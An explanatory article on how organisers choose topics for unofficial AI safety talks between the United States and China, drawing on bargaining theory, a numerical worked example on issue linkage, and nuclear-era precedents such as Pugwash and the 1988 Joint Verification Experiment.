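# Choosing topics for AI safety talks between rival states

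## Unofficial AI safety talks and what sits on their agendas

Unofficial AI safety talks are meetings where scientists, scholars, company staff and former officials from rival states discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without negotiating for their governments. The best-documented ones bring together people from China and Western countries, especially the United States. The organisers must settle an agenda, which includes both the topics participants agree to discuss and those they agree, openly or tacitly, to avoid.

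Diplomats classify talks between states by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial talks between private citizens, such as scientists, scholars and former officials; the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. Track 1.5 talks include some serving officials, usually in a personal capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Track 1.5 talks let officials go beyond their talking points and test the other side's reaction to an idea, while Track II participants may speak even more freely because nobody expects them to defend a government's position.

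The line between Track II and Track 1.5 is blurred in practice. In Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, a standard handbook, Track II participants range from people with no official ties to officials "acting in their private capacity", whom others would place in Track 1.5. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American ones, which may limit what they can say and affects how others interpret it.

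Think tanks and universities commonly organise these talks, often in pairs with one host from each country. In April 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a Track II meeting online, with a chair from each. Its two themes were US-China cooperation and competition over AI, and the spread of AI in developing countries (CISS, 2025). The Brookings Institution, also in Washington, has run a dialogue with Tsinghua for seven years, and prominent computer scientists convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Track 1.5 meetings tend to have broader agendas. A department of the Chinese Communist Party and the Asia Society, a New York institution, hosted one in August 2026 with about 40 participants (Feng, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026). Its programme covered political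 trust and trade as well as AI (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026).

### How many talks there are

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counted eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two dealt mainly with frontier AI safety, the risks of the most capable models. At the time, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. The participants were mostly foreign policy and military experts, with few scientists, company representatives or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. This affects which topics are suitable, because a group without people who test AI models will make little progress on testing methods.

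By September 2026 Concordia AI's count stood at 12, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the earlier one covers every AI-focused dialogue, including military ones, while Kimmel calls all 12 "Track IIs" and gives no criteria for the count. Either way, there are so few dialogues that the habits of a few organisers can shape most of the record.

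Concordia AI counts only talks between China and the West, so its figures neither show nor rule out similar talks with Russia. Unofficial diplomacy in general extends well beyond China and the West, and USIP credits it with small advances between India and Pakistan and over North Korea. But nearly all the published evidence on AI safety agendas concerns the United States and China, so anyone planning talks with Russia would be drawing lessons from a different relationship.

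### What the talks can produce

Nobody at a Track II meeting can bind a state. The most modest result is a shared understanding of terms, and even that can take years. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined one US-China series around 2020. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), he recalled that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions. Even the English word "system" might become "platform" when translated into Chinese and back. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has produced a bilateral glossary of AI terms, which China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists among the main pieces of joint work between the two countries.

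Some meetings also produce a public statement. Guest and colleagues favour this because it shows each country that experts in the other are worried too. Without that knowledge, developers on both sides may put off safety measures because they believe their rivals will not reciprocate.

The third product is advice to governments, given in memos, in private briefings or, as one participant told DefenseScoop, "over a beer" with old colleagues. This is useful to officials because, as R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), they lack the time for 100-hour dialogues and keep "total deniability" about whatever the experts come up with. It is hard to tell how much effect the advice has. The participant who spoke to DefenseScoop believed that without earlier Track II work, AI would probably not have been among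 the listed results of the November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. That is plausible, since officials rarely raise an unfamiliar subject with their leaders without preparation, but the participant was judging their own influence.

### How an agenda takes shape

An agenda usually starts with somebody's proposal. In the series that Shanahan joined, one expert suggested AI as a topic around 2018. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to propose a narrow topic, because a meeting that covers every possible harm from AI will treat each one superficially. They also want participants to have real influence over the result. Their advice deserves some caution because they drew it from Cold War scientific conferences, handbooks on ending violent conflicts and their own reasoning, and they acknowledge having little experience of AI safety dialogues.

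The next step is to sound out government officials. Before the Thailand meeting of May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices and arranged to meet them again afterwards. The Americans could only hope that their Chinese counterparts were doing the same. Governments can also get this kind of preparation wrong. Ryan Hass, who leads the Brookings side's China work, blames the poor result of the official US-China meeting on AI in 2024 on the delegations' different expectations of the agenda.

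Other topics are dropped before anyone drafts a programme. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) made their recommendations after excluding topics they judged too sensitive or too entangled in existing tensions. Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators ask participants to set aside wider disagreements about US-China relations during the meeting, which they call a difficult trade-off because those disagreements are important. These exclusions are hard to see from outside. Many meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and published summaries list what people discussed. If a topic is missing from a summary, a delegation may have refused it, or nobody may have thought to raise it.

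It helps to know in which way a topic is absent. A ban means that the parties will not raise it at all, often because another channel deals with it. Postponement means that they expect to come to it once they have the vocabulary or the trust; Shanahan's group spent its early meetings on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct before it took up the testing of military AI. (Its later plan to discuss AI and chemical or biological weapons was something else, a new topic that advances in biological design software had thrown up.)

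Narrowing a topic keeps part of it on the agenda. The Chinese participants in that series first preferred to discuss broad principles. The Americans responded with a role-play between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which a fault in a weapon's algorithm leads it to kill the other country's pilot. The players found that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. The group could then move to a smaller question that specialists could work on, namely what standards an investigation after such an accident should meet, given that neither country would let the other's government lead it.

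### The topics organisers usually include

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily regain control of them. The topic suits talks between rivals because such a system would endanger the country that built it as well as everyone else. Both governments have given the risk some recognition. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that Xi Jinping called in Washington in September 2026 for AI to stay under human control, and that the two governments agreed there on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but not on slowing anything down. It is less clear how widely the Chinese state shares the concern. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference in July, found that regulators were preoccupied with information security and judged that proposals about loss of control were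 unlikely to gain support. By September, however, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk.

Non-state misuse, the use of AI by criminals, terrorists or other private actors to cause serious harm, is probably the easiest topic to justify in both capitals. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the planned government talks aimed to keep powerful models from non-state actors. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes that remark and summarises an essay by Xiao Qian of CISS that ranks the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to such actors among the most pressing risks. The two sides agree less on remedies. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter.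 Critics in Washington regard this as proliferation, while Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns in the same newsletter against using AI security as a pretext for restricting open-source models.

Evaluation methods are ways of testing AI models before and after release. The most relevant here are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each government has its own reasons to want reliable tests, and Xiao proposes technical exchanges on them. Cai makes reciprocity a condition, saying China would not accept a passive role in assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Sharing test results also raises a security concern, because they can show a rival how advanced a country's models are. This is one reason to compare methods without sharing scores.

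Verification means checking another party's claims about its AI systems, its computing hardware or its compliance with an agreement. In 2015, without a way to verify compliance, the US and China promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets carried out "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel recounts that neither government trusted the other to judge intent, so the promise was short-lived and unenforceable. Washington would want proof before relying on a Chinese commitment about AI. Beijing is hesitant about the openness that proof requires, and may suspect that verification is a way to contain its rise. The subject is easier for unofficial (Track II) talks than for official (Track I) ones, because experts can study how checking might work without asking either government to open a data centre.

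### The topics they usually leave out

Export controls are government limits on selling or supplying goods and services abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and access to them. Washington uses them to slow China's progress in AI, and Beijing wants them lifted. They affect safety discussions even when nobody mentions them: Chinese state media have accused the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel thinks economic channels already handle the subject and should keep it. Safety talks usually exclude export controls, but unofficial diplomacy does not always do so. Participants in the dialogue behind the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) discussed semiconductors when they met in Beijing that October.

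Taiwan is a self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory and Washington supplies with arms. Its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, which makes it relevant to discussions of AI. AI experts could not settle its status, and the dispute more often stops talks than appears on their agendas. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues with the United States.

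Military applications range from autonomous weapons to AI in the command of nuclear forces. Guest and colleagues suggest not dwelling on them, because people tend to see national security as a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, and may leave the talks keener to build powerful systems than to make them safe. But the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and Shanahan's series put military AI at the centre because both governments also fear that AI could drag them into a war neither intended. Organisers who leave it out give up the subject on which a misunderstanding could do the most immediate damage.

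### What kinds of evidence bear on the choice

Nobody has run a controlled experiment that gives comparable groups different agendas and measures the results. Nobody is likely to, because there are only about a dozen dialogues to study. The evidence is indirect, and different parts of it bear on different questions.

Bargaining theory can show under which assumptions adding an issue creates or removes room for agreement, but it can't show whether those assumptions fit Washington and Beijing. The record of nuclear talks shows what hostile states managed to discuss, but governments owned nuclear technology, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Studies of disclosure, such as *Topics for Track IIs* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sort topics by how much a rival might learn from the discussion.

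Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. This method finds shared wording, but the same words can have different meanings. Kimmel points out that "controllable" AI can refer to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology from foreigners. Polls of experts draw on experience that documents lack, though Kimmel's had only 13 respondents, found through professional contacts and referrals. Published statements from scientists' dialogues show what the participants were willing to sign, but not what they dropped to reach agreement. Official talks come closest to a real test because governments have something to lose when they accept or refuse a topic. However, there have been very few official talks, and each took place amid disputes over trade and security that could have decided the outcome regardless of the agenda.

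## What bargaining theory says about including or excluding an issue

The parties to a negotiation choose which issues to bargain over, though students of negotiation often treat the list as fixed. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) argued that this choice can decide the outcome. Adding an issue can make a deal possible, prevent one that was within reach, or give one side better terms. The effect depends on what each party wants from each issue and whether it can trust the other to deliver.

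### Outcomes that both sides want to avoid

In *Why Nations Cooperate*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1990) distinguishes two problems that give self-interested states a reason to decide something jointly. In one, which he calls a dilemma of common aversions, the parties agree on at least one outcome they want to avoid but may disagree about which alternative is best, and what each should do depends on what the other does. For example, two drivers who reach a crossroads together both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. A rule that the car on the right has priority solves the problem and needs little policing, because a driver who ignores it risks a crash. Aviation has a similar rule about language. Pilots and controllers may speak any language they share, but control centres must have enough English speakers on duty for pilots who don't know the local language.

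A dilemma of common interests is harder. Both parties are better off if both hold back, but each does better still by cheating while the other keeps its word. Game theorists call the standard case the prisoner's dilemma, and Stein's examples include arms limits and price-fixing cartels. Such an agreement has to define cheating, and each party must be able to detect it quickly.

A common aversion is easier to settle mainly because nobody gains by secretly breaking a rule that keeps both sides from crashing. A party that breaks such a rule does so openly, even though this harms it too, to press for a different rule. That pressure can still be serious. A rule that Cadillacs always go before Volkswagens would prevent crashes just as well as priority from the right, but Volkswagen drivers would have good reason to object. Cai Cuihong makes a similar objection to assessment frameworks that the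 United States alone has defined.

Two sides that share a fear may still face the harder kind of problem. Stein classes overgrazing as a dilemma of common interests, not common aversions, because although no herder wants a ruined pasture, each would rather join in ruining it than hold back while the others ruin it. Loss of control over AI may be similar. If each government would rather race alongside a reckless rival than stand aside, a promise of restraint will need verification, however frightened both governments are. If each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and mainly need to know each other's preferences. The public statements that Guest and colleagues favour could be enough in the second case, but not in the first.

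Issues under the same topic can therefore differ in how hard they are. Under "loss of control", for example, agreeing what counts as an AI incident and whom to telephone about it is like choosing a rule for the crossroads, while agreeing not to train a dangerous system is more like limiting grazing. An organiser can put either issue on the programme without the other.

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, made the general case for splitting disputes into smaller issues in a 1964 essay, *Fractionating Conflict*. Smaller issues carry lower stakes, and the parties can settle some while others stay open. Fisher worked with game theorists. According to *Getting to Peace* (2016), a study of his scholarship, he defended parts of their method as a guide to how people should reason but denied that it described how they actually reason.

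### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Both of Stein's dilemmas assume that each party cares about its own results. If the parties care only about their lead over each other, an agreement that would have made both better off no longer attracts either of them. In a prisoner's dilemma with outcomes scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), each party gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Neither party has a lead when both hold back or when both cheat, so parties that care only about the lead value both outcomes at 0 and have no reason to prefer mutual restraint.

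Chip controls come close to a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss, since Washington uses them to slow China's progress. But most topics mix conflict with shared interest. A joint pause in training would lower the risk of an accident for both countries, but it would also freeze any lead one of them had. People can find this mixture hard to grasp. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, recalls that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had not understood before reading the book that a conflict could be non-zero-sum.

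The mixture can also change over time. Stein describes how governments shared out radio frequencies largely by letting each claim an unused one, because all of them wanted to avoid interference. As the number of countries grew, the worst outcome for newcomers became having no frequency at all, and some preferred interference to that. A government that feared falling behind in AI more than it feared an accident might think about safety rules the same way.

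### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China could agree on any combination of three issues. The numbers are invented. Reaching no deal is worth 0 to each side, and a deal's value to each side is the sum of the values that side places on the issues included.

- **Issue A, shared accident risk,** is worth 4 to each side.
- **Issue B, looser chip controls,** is worth 6 to China and costs the United States 5.
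- **Issue C, intrusive transparency,** is worth 3 to the United States and costs China 2.

| Agreement | United States | China | Do both prefer it to no deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B | −5 | 6 | No |
| C | 3 | −2 | No |
| A + B | −1 | 10 | No |
| A + C | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| B + C | −2 | 4 | No |
| A + B + C | 2 | 8 | Yes |

A deal on A alone would succeed, but a deal on B or C alone would fail because one side would lose. Both sides also prefer a package of all three to no deal, but the United States would rather have A alone (4 against 2) and China would rather have the package (8 against 4). This example includes all the effects that Sebenius lists. Adding B to A prevents a deal because the United States falls below zero. Adding C to A and B makes a deal possible again. Adding C to A alone still allows a deal but shifts the gains towards the United States.

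Issue linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) thought that most well-publicised proposals for linkage came from governments trying to use their strength in one area to get their way in others. President Nixon, for instance, got Japan to accept limits on its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa. Tollison and Willett focused instead on linkage as exchange, where each side gives way on what it values less and both gain.

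The full package is closer to leverage than to an exchange of chips for transparency, because B and C together leave the United States 2 worse off, a loss that would come out of its gains from A. If the value of B scales evenly, including only half of it reduces the United States' loss from B to 2.5 and gives China 3. Combined with A and C in full, that gives the United States 4.5 and China 5, so both prefer the package to A alone. The same is true for any share of B between one third and three fifths. Fisher's advice to split issues and the economists' advice to link them are compatible, because an issue that is too big to trade whole may be tradable in part.

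Rivalry makes the United States more likely to reject the full package than to reject A. Suppose the United States subtracts from its own gain a quarter of whatever China gains. The package is then worth nothing to it (2 minus 2), while A is still worth 3. If it subtracts more than a quarter, it will reject the package, but it will accept A as long as it subtracts less than the whole of China's gain.

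Real negotiations are more complicated than the example, which treats each country as a single actor with known preferences. Sebenius warns that unforeseen connections between issues, organisational problems and the cost of bargaining can upset this kind of analysis. Linkage can also damage an issue that was going well. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) models talks that join a public good, such as environmental protection, to another economic issue. Countries are tempted to enjoy a public good without contributing to it, and linkage can persuade more of them to contribute. But Carraro and Marchiori point out that it can also reduce the number willing to cooperate on the other issue.

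### Who gains when an issue stays off the agenda

Leaving an issue out preserves the status quo, which favours the side that is content with it. With B off the agenda, American chip controls stay in place and nobody has to defend them. Chinese participants could reasonably see a meeting devoted to accident risk as serving an American agenda, even though A is worth the same to both countries. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962), which Sebenius cites, makes the broader point that people exercise power by keeping a question from coming up, as well as by winning the argument about it.

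Leaving out C, however, favours China, because it protects Chinese secrecy and rules out A + C, the deal the United States would like best. Dropping both issues removes one demand from each side, which is easier to defend than dropping B alone, though the two sides may not lose equally. In the example, China's payoff from A alone is 4 lower than from the best deal it could get the United States to accept, while the United States' payoff is 3 lower than from A + C.

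China could respond by refusing A without B. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, use "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements cover several issues at once. Here the tie-in rules out A alone and A + C. The United States won't accept A + B, so it must choose between the full package, which gives it 2, and no deal, which gives it nothing. If it accepts the package, China gets 8 instead of 4. If it refuses to discuss chips at all, both sides get nothing and the accident risk to both remains.

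The threat is risky for China too, because China gives up a sure 4 for a chance of 8, which is worthwhile only if it puts the chance of an American retreat above one half. By refusing, the United States gives up a sure 2 for a chance of 4, which makes sense at the same odds. Each side therefore has a reason to commit itself early and publicly, so that the other has to yield. Stein notes that pre-empting the other side like this is dangerous, because if the oncoming driver fails to swerve, the two collide. A dispute over the agenda can thus itself be a common aversion, in which both sides want the talks to happen but prefer different terms.

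### Easy issues first, or hard ones

An organiser who accepts that the hard issues matter may still want to postpone them, to build trust, habit and momentum first. In *Small Wins*, the psychologist Karl Weick argued that people think badly about enormous problems because they feel overwhelmed and agitated. He thought a series of concrete, completed results of moderate importance was more manageable, and that it built a pattern that attracts allies and deters opponents. Weick was writing about social problems, where opponents usually take no part in the decisions, whereas in talks between rival states the opponent has to agree to the next step.

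The case against settling easy issues first is that early agreements use up the leverage needed for later ones. In the example, once the two sides have settled A, the remaining issues, B and C, together give the United States −2. It would have accepted them in a package with A but now has no reason to, and China lost its leverage when it agreed to A. This problem disappears if the remaining issues can form a deal that both sides would accept without A. C with half of B gives the United States 0.5 and China 1, so both would still sign it after settling A. An organiser can ask whether the postponed issues could form such a deal, or whether they would be accepted only in a package with the easy one.

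The other objection is that the parties may never get to the hard issues. Much of the argument about this concerns the Oslo process between Israel and the Palestinians. According to Chatham House, the first Oslo agreement set up interim Palestinian self-government for no more than five years and left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security and borders to be negotiated during that period, without even outlining a final settlement. USIP's *How Not to Make Peace* says that distrust in such a process leads each side to make only concessions it can easily take back and to ask the other to prove its good faith first. Golubev, in *On Fragility of the Incremental Approach to Ethno-Political Conflict Resolution*, studied American mediation in the region and concluded that negotiators should abandon the step-by-step approach and take up the core issues without delay.

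The same history offers evidence for the other view. Barak (2005), in *The Failure of the Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process, 1993-2000*, shows that earlier Arab-Israeli peacemaking inspired Oslo. The American Interest's *The Myth of Failed Peace* (2018) says the United States deliberately chose step-by-step measures in that earlier effort over a single attempt at peace, and Egypt and Israel did sign a treaty in 1979. During the Clinton years, Brookings' *The Middle East* advised against leaping to the final issues because the attempt would probably fail and leave matters far worse. Negotiators took up those issues in 2000 and failed. Crisis Group's *The Last Negotiation* (2002) reports that many people had by then concluded that only another interim deal could work, though it disputes that view.

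So gradual talks preceded both a success and a failure, and direct talks on the core issues also failed. These cases differed in many ways besides the order of issues, and a territorial conflict between two peoples is very different from a discussion of AI testing. The evidence doesn't justify a general rule in favour of either order. Oslo does suggest a precaution for parties that postpone issues: writing down what they have postponed and what they expect to happen when they return to it.

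### What changes when nobody can make concessions

The payoffs in the example come from government decisions, which Track II participants cannot make, so the United States does not lose 5 by talking about B, and China does not lose 2 by agreeing to hear about C. This removes the main argument for a broad agenda, that the parties can trade across issues. An organiser who adds export controls for balance gives the Chinese participants a chance to discuss them, but no concession. The worry about giving up bargaining chips too early is also much weaker, because the participants hold none. They can still weaken their government's position, though, as when a former official lets slip that Washington would settle for half of B and gets nothing in return.

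Unofficial experts can still look for packages. To find out that half of B would work but all of it would not, they need information about both sides' priorities. Officials may be unwilling to explore this openly because they fear the other side will treat a question as an offer. This is a reason to put a hard issue on the agenda, if the participants know enough about it. AI scientists could probably work out which forms of transparency would reveal least about a model, but they would have less to contribute on the design of chip licences.

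A broad agenda can also show which issues matter most to each side. Trager (2024) observes in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that countries often admit to being less resolute on one issue than on another, as President Kennedy did when he tried to convince Khrushchev that the United States would not give way over Berlin. Such an admission is believable partly because it weakens the speaker's bargaining position on the lesser issue. A private scholar loses little or nothing by making one, so the other side has less reason to believe it.

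Stein's distinction is more useful here than calculating what the two sides could trade. When both sides want to avoid the same outcome, conventions can work without an institution to enforce them, and researchers or companies can adopt some of them without waiting for a treaty. A shared glossary, a standard incident report form or a common test procedure could help as soon as enough people on both sides use it. Where each side would gain by cheating, governments or companies still have to let inspectors in.

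Participants' preferences can mislead an organiser about which issues are easy. Scientists who worry about loss of control may value an agreement on accident risk more than their governments do, and care less about national advantage. Quick agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that A is worth 4 to either government.

Governments can still use linkage against unofficial talks by controlling who attends. Beijing cannot trade chip controls for accident prevention at a Track II meeting, but it can discourage its scholars from attending one that leaves chip controls out. Participants also have to consider audiences at home. *Principled Negotiations and Complex Peace Processes* notes that an agenda affects how constituents see the participants as well as what the participants discuss. A Chinese scientist may be happy to discuss only accident risk but still have to explain to colleagues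 in Beijing why chip controls were not on the agenda.

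## What nuclear-era talks between rivals chose to discuss

American scientists and officials discussed nuclear weapons with their Soviet and Chinese counterparts through long periods of hostility. People who propose AI talks often cite four episodes as precedents: the early Pugwash conferences, the American sharing of a nuclear locking device, a 1988 joint experiment on measuring nuclear tests, and exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in the 1990s. Only Pugwash was a Track II dialogue. Governments decided to share the locking device and run the joint experiment, and the laboratories needed government permission for their topics. Most of this history therefore shows what governments would allow, and private citizens may be able to do more or less than that.

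### Pugwash and the detection of nuclear tests

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned of thermonuclear war and called on scientists to meet. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who helped organise the meetings, had settled an agenda by 1955. The first conference meant to follow it was planned for New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell cancelled the conference after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising.

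Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, about 70% of them physicists, met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that they discussed the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, its international control, and the responsibility of scientists. He had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants agreed on most points. He gave much of the credit to their trust in one another's scientific work.

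The organisers of the Pugwash conferences kept the contest between communism and capitalism out of the discussions as far as they could, and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had asked readers to set aside their feelings about it. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the leaders were also wary of using the word "peace" because Western critics associated it with Soviet propaganda.

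Pugwash also tried both broad and narrow agendas. In 1962 it held a small, informal conference on disarmament in Cambridge, then a large, formal one in London that covered many topics. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Dyson (1962) reported that everyone who attended both found the small one much more useful. The comparison is not entirely fair to broad agendas, since the London meeting also had to elect a committee and set policy. But the policy it set was to hold only small, specialised meetings for the next four or five years.

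Much of the work concerned a ban on nuclear tests, particularly how to detect cheating. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Underground explosions send out seismic waves that can look like those of an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow regarded such visits as a cover for spying. At a Harvard panel of Pugwash participants, the biologist Matthew Meselson explained that the Russians saw secrecy as making up for America's larger number of missiles (Bevard, 1962). Inspection was thus a technical topic with military consequences, and better seismometers could limit the loss of secrecy by reducing the number of visits needed.

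One proposal was the "black box", a sealed automatic seismic station that would record tremors on a country's territory without foreign staff. In a letter reprinted in the Pugwash newsletter (Pugwash 1963), Rotblat conceded that somebody else may have thought of it earlier. He thought it became important only when eminent American and Soviet scientists proposed it in a joint paper, and that it then helped bring the official positions closer. But the two governments still hadn't agreed by early 1963, when Moscow was offering three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could watch the other from outside. It didn't ban underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

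A month later, Pugwash participants in Dubrovnik were still working on the part the treaty had left out. They proposed that the nuclear powers exchange seismic records and that specialists from several countries run a station together. Rotblat's letter describes another idea from the meeting: a country could demand inspections beyond its quota if it deposited a large sum, say $100 million, which it would lose if the demand proved unjustified. A government that saw a 30% chance that a tremor was a bomb would expect to lose $70 million by asking for an inspection, so it would ask only if a 30% chance of catching a violation was worth more than that. No treaty included the scheme, but it changed the question from how many inspections to allow to how much a country should pay for an unjustified one.

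Governments had already tried a purely technical agenda themselves. In 1958 they sent experts from both blocs to Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, leaving aside whether to stop testing. The experts agreed on a report that proposed a detection network. Jacobson and Stein's history of the test-ban negotiations covers the diplomatic talks that followed. Within months of the report, the United States said new data from its own underground explosions showed that it would be harder for the network to distinguish bombs from earthquakes than the experts had thought. To Moscow this looked like going back on an agreement. An agreed technical finding can therefore cause distrust when the science changes, unless the parties have also agreed how to revise it.

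It is hard to say how much influence Pugwash had. Pugwash (1964) claimed there was little doubt that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to keep a minimum deterrent force during disarmament, but the organisation was judging its own influence. In 1963, a columnist in the *New Scientist* thought that professional institutes had overtaken Pugwash as a source of ideas and that its value now lay in being an unofficial channel. Rotblat disagreed, partly because the institutes were all in either the East or the West and could not confront each other's views directly.

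Western scientists who met with Soviet colleagues risked being called communists or dupes. In 1960 the Soviet government invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Some committee members were inclined to accept because Pugwash shared the congress's aim, but Rotblat was opposed because he saw the congress as an obvious propaganda exercise. Alexander Topchiev, the Soviet scientist who had presented the invitation, privately thanked him afterwards. A topic that both sides sincerely care about can still discredit a dialogue if one government is campaigning on it.

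### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, when it worried about who might get control of its weapons in Europe. It also had an interest in the Soviet Union locking its own weapons, because a bomb used by a disobedient officer would do as much damage as one used on orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the devices in a public speech at the University of Michigan.

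*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses American advice to the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons controls to show that a leading country may give a rival safety technology for its own benefit. The paper attributes the sharing to a clear common interest in preventing accidents and to the simplicity of the early devices, which Americans could explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. It is uncertain how much the advice influenced the Soviet Union's own controls.

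The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's central argument in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) is that two governments may both want to share a safety technology and still fail if it is complex. The owner of a simple device can explain the principle and let the other side's engineers build their own version. A complex device is bound up with the weapon's design, so a useful explanation of it reveals part of that design. Sharing it also requires passing on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and can't easily write down. That takes long contact between scientists who trust each other, which creates more chances for secrets to leak.

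Nuclear weapon locks became harder to share without revealing weapon design. An early one was close to a combination lock added to a bomb. Engineers built later American versions deep into the weapon's electronics so that a thief could not simply bypass them. Fully explaining how to install one therefore required discussing the warhead. McNaughton could tell an audience what the early locks were for, but a lecture would not have been enough to transfer the later technology.

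China's request for help only partly fits this argument. In the early 1980s, Chinese specialists asked Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for help with permissive action links while he was visiting their test site. Agnew took the request to Washington, where officials refused. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that they cited the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and that Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. That treaty didn't exist when McNaughton gave his speech. Law and politics had changed along with the technology, so comparing the two cases can't show how much the technology's complexity mattered by itself.

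Organisers can still use Ding's argument to assess each topic by asking how much one side would have to explain about its AI systems before the other could use the safety measure. An incident-reporting form requires very little explanation, while a training method that makes a model harder to misuse may require a great deal. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly uses the same history to suggest that risk-management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical cooperation. It also concludes that earlier contact between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation. These two pieces of advice conflict, because an agenda limited to protocols gives technical experts little reason to attend.

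### The Joint Verification Experiment

In treaties signed in 1974 and 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. Neither treaty had entered into force by the mid-1980s, in part because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Estimating an explosion's size from distant seismic readings requires knowledge of the local rock. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers can calculate the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviets preferred seismology, which kept foreigners farther from the bomb.

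The American and Soviet governments agreed to try out methods of measuring nuclear explosions together. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took their instruments to an American test in Nevada, and in September the Americans did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The agenda covered how to measure an explosion but not whether to stop testing altogether, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted and the Reagan administration refused. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty came into force that December.

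The main risk was that instruments placed next to a bomb might record more than the size of the explosion, and the 1990 rules let the host country use equipment to block signals that would reveal other things about the device. There was also a political drawback, because both governments had spent years on measuring explosions that supporters of a complete ban thought should not take place.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as cooperation between intense rivals that helped advance arms control. But the first treaty was already 14 years old by then, so both sides knew which number they had to measure and how accurately. Researchers doing similar work on AI do not yet have an agreed limit from which to work out what their checking methods must detect.

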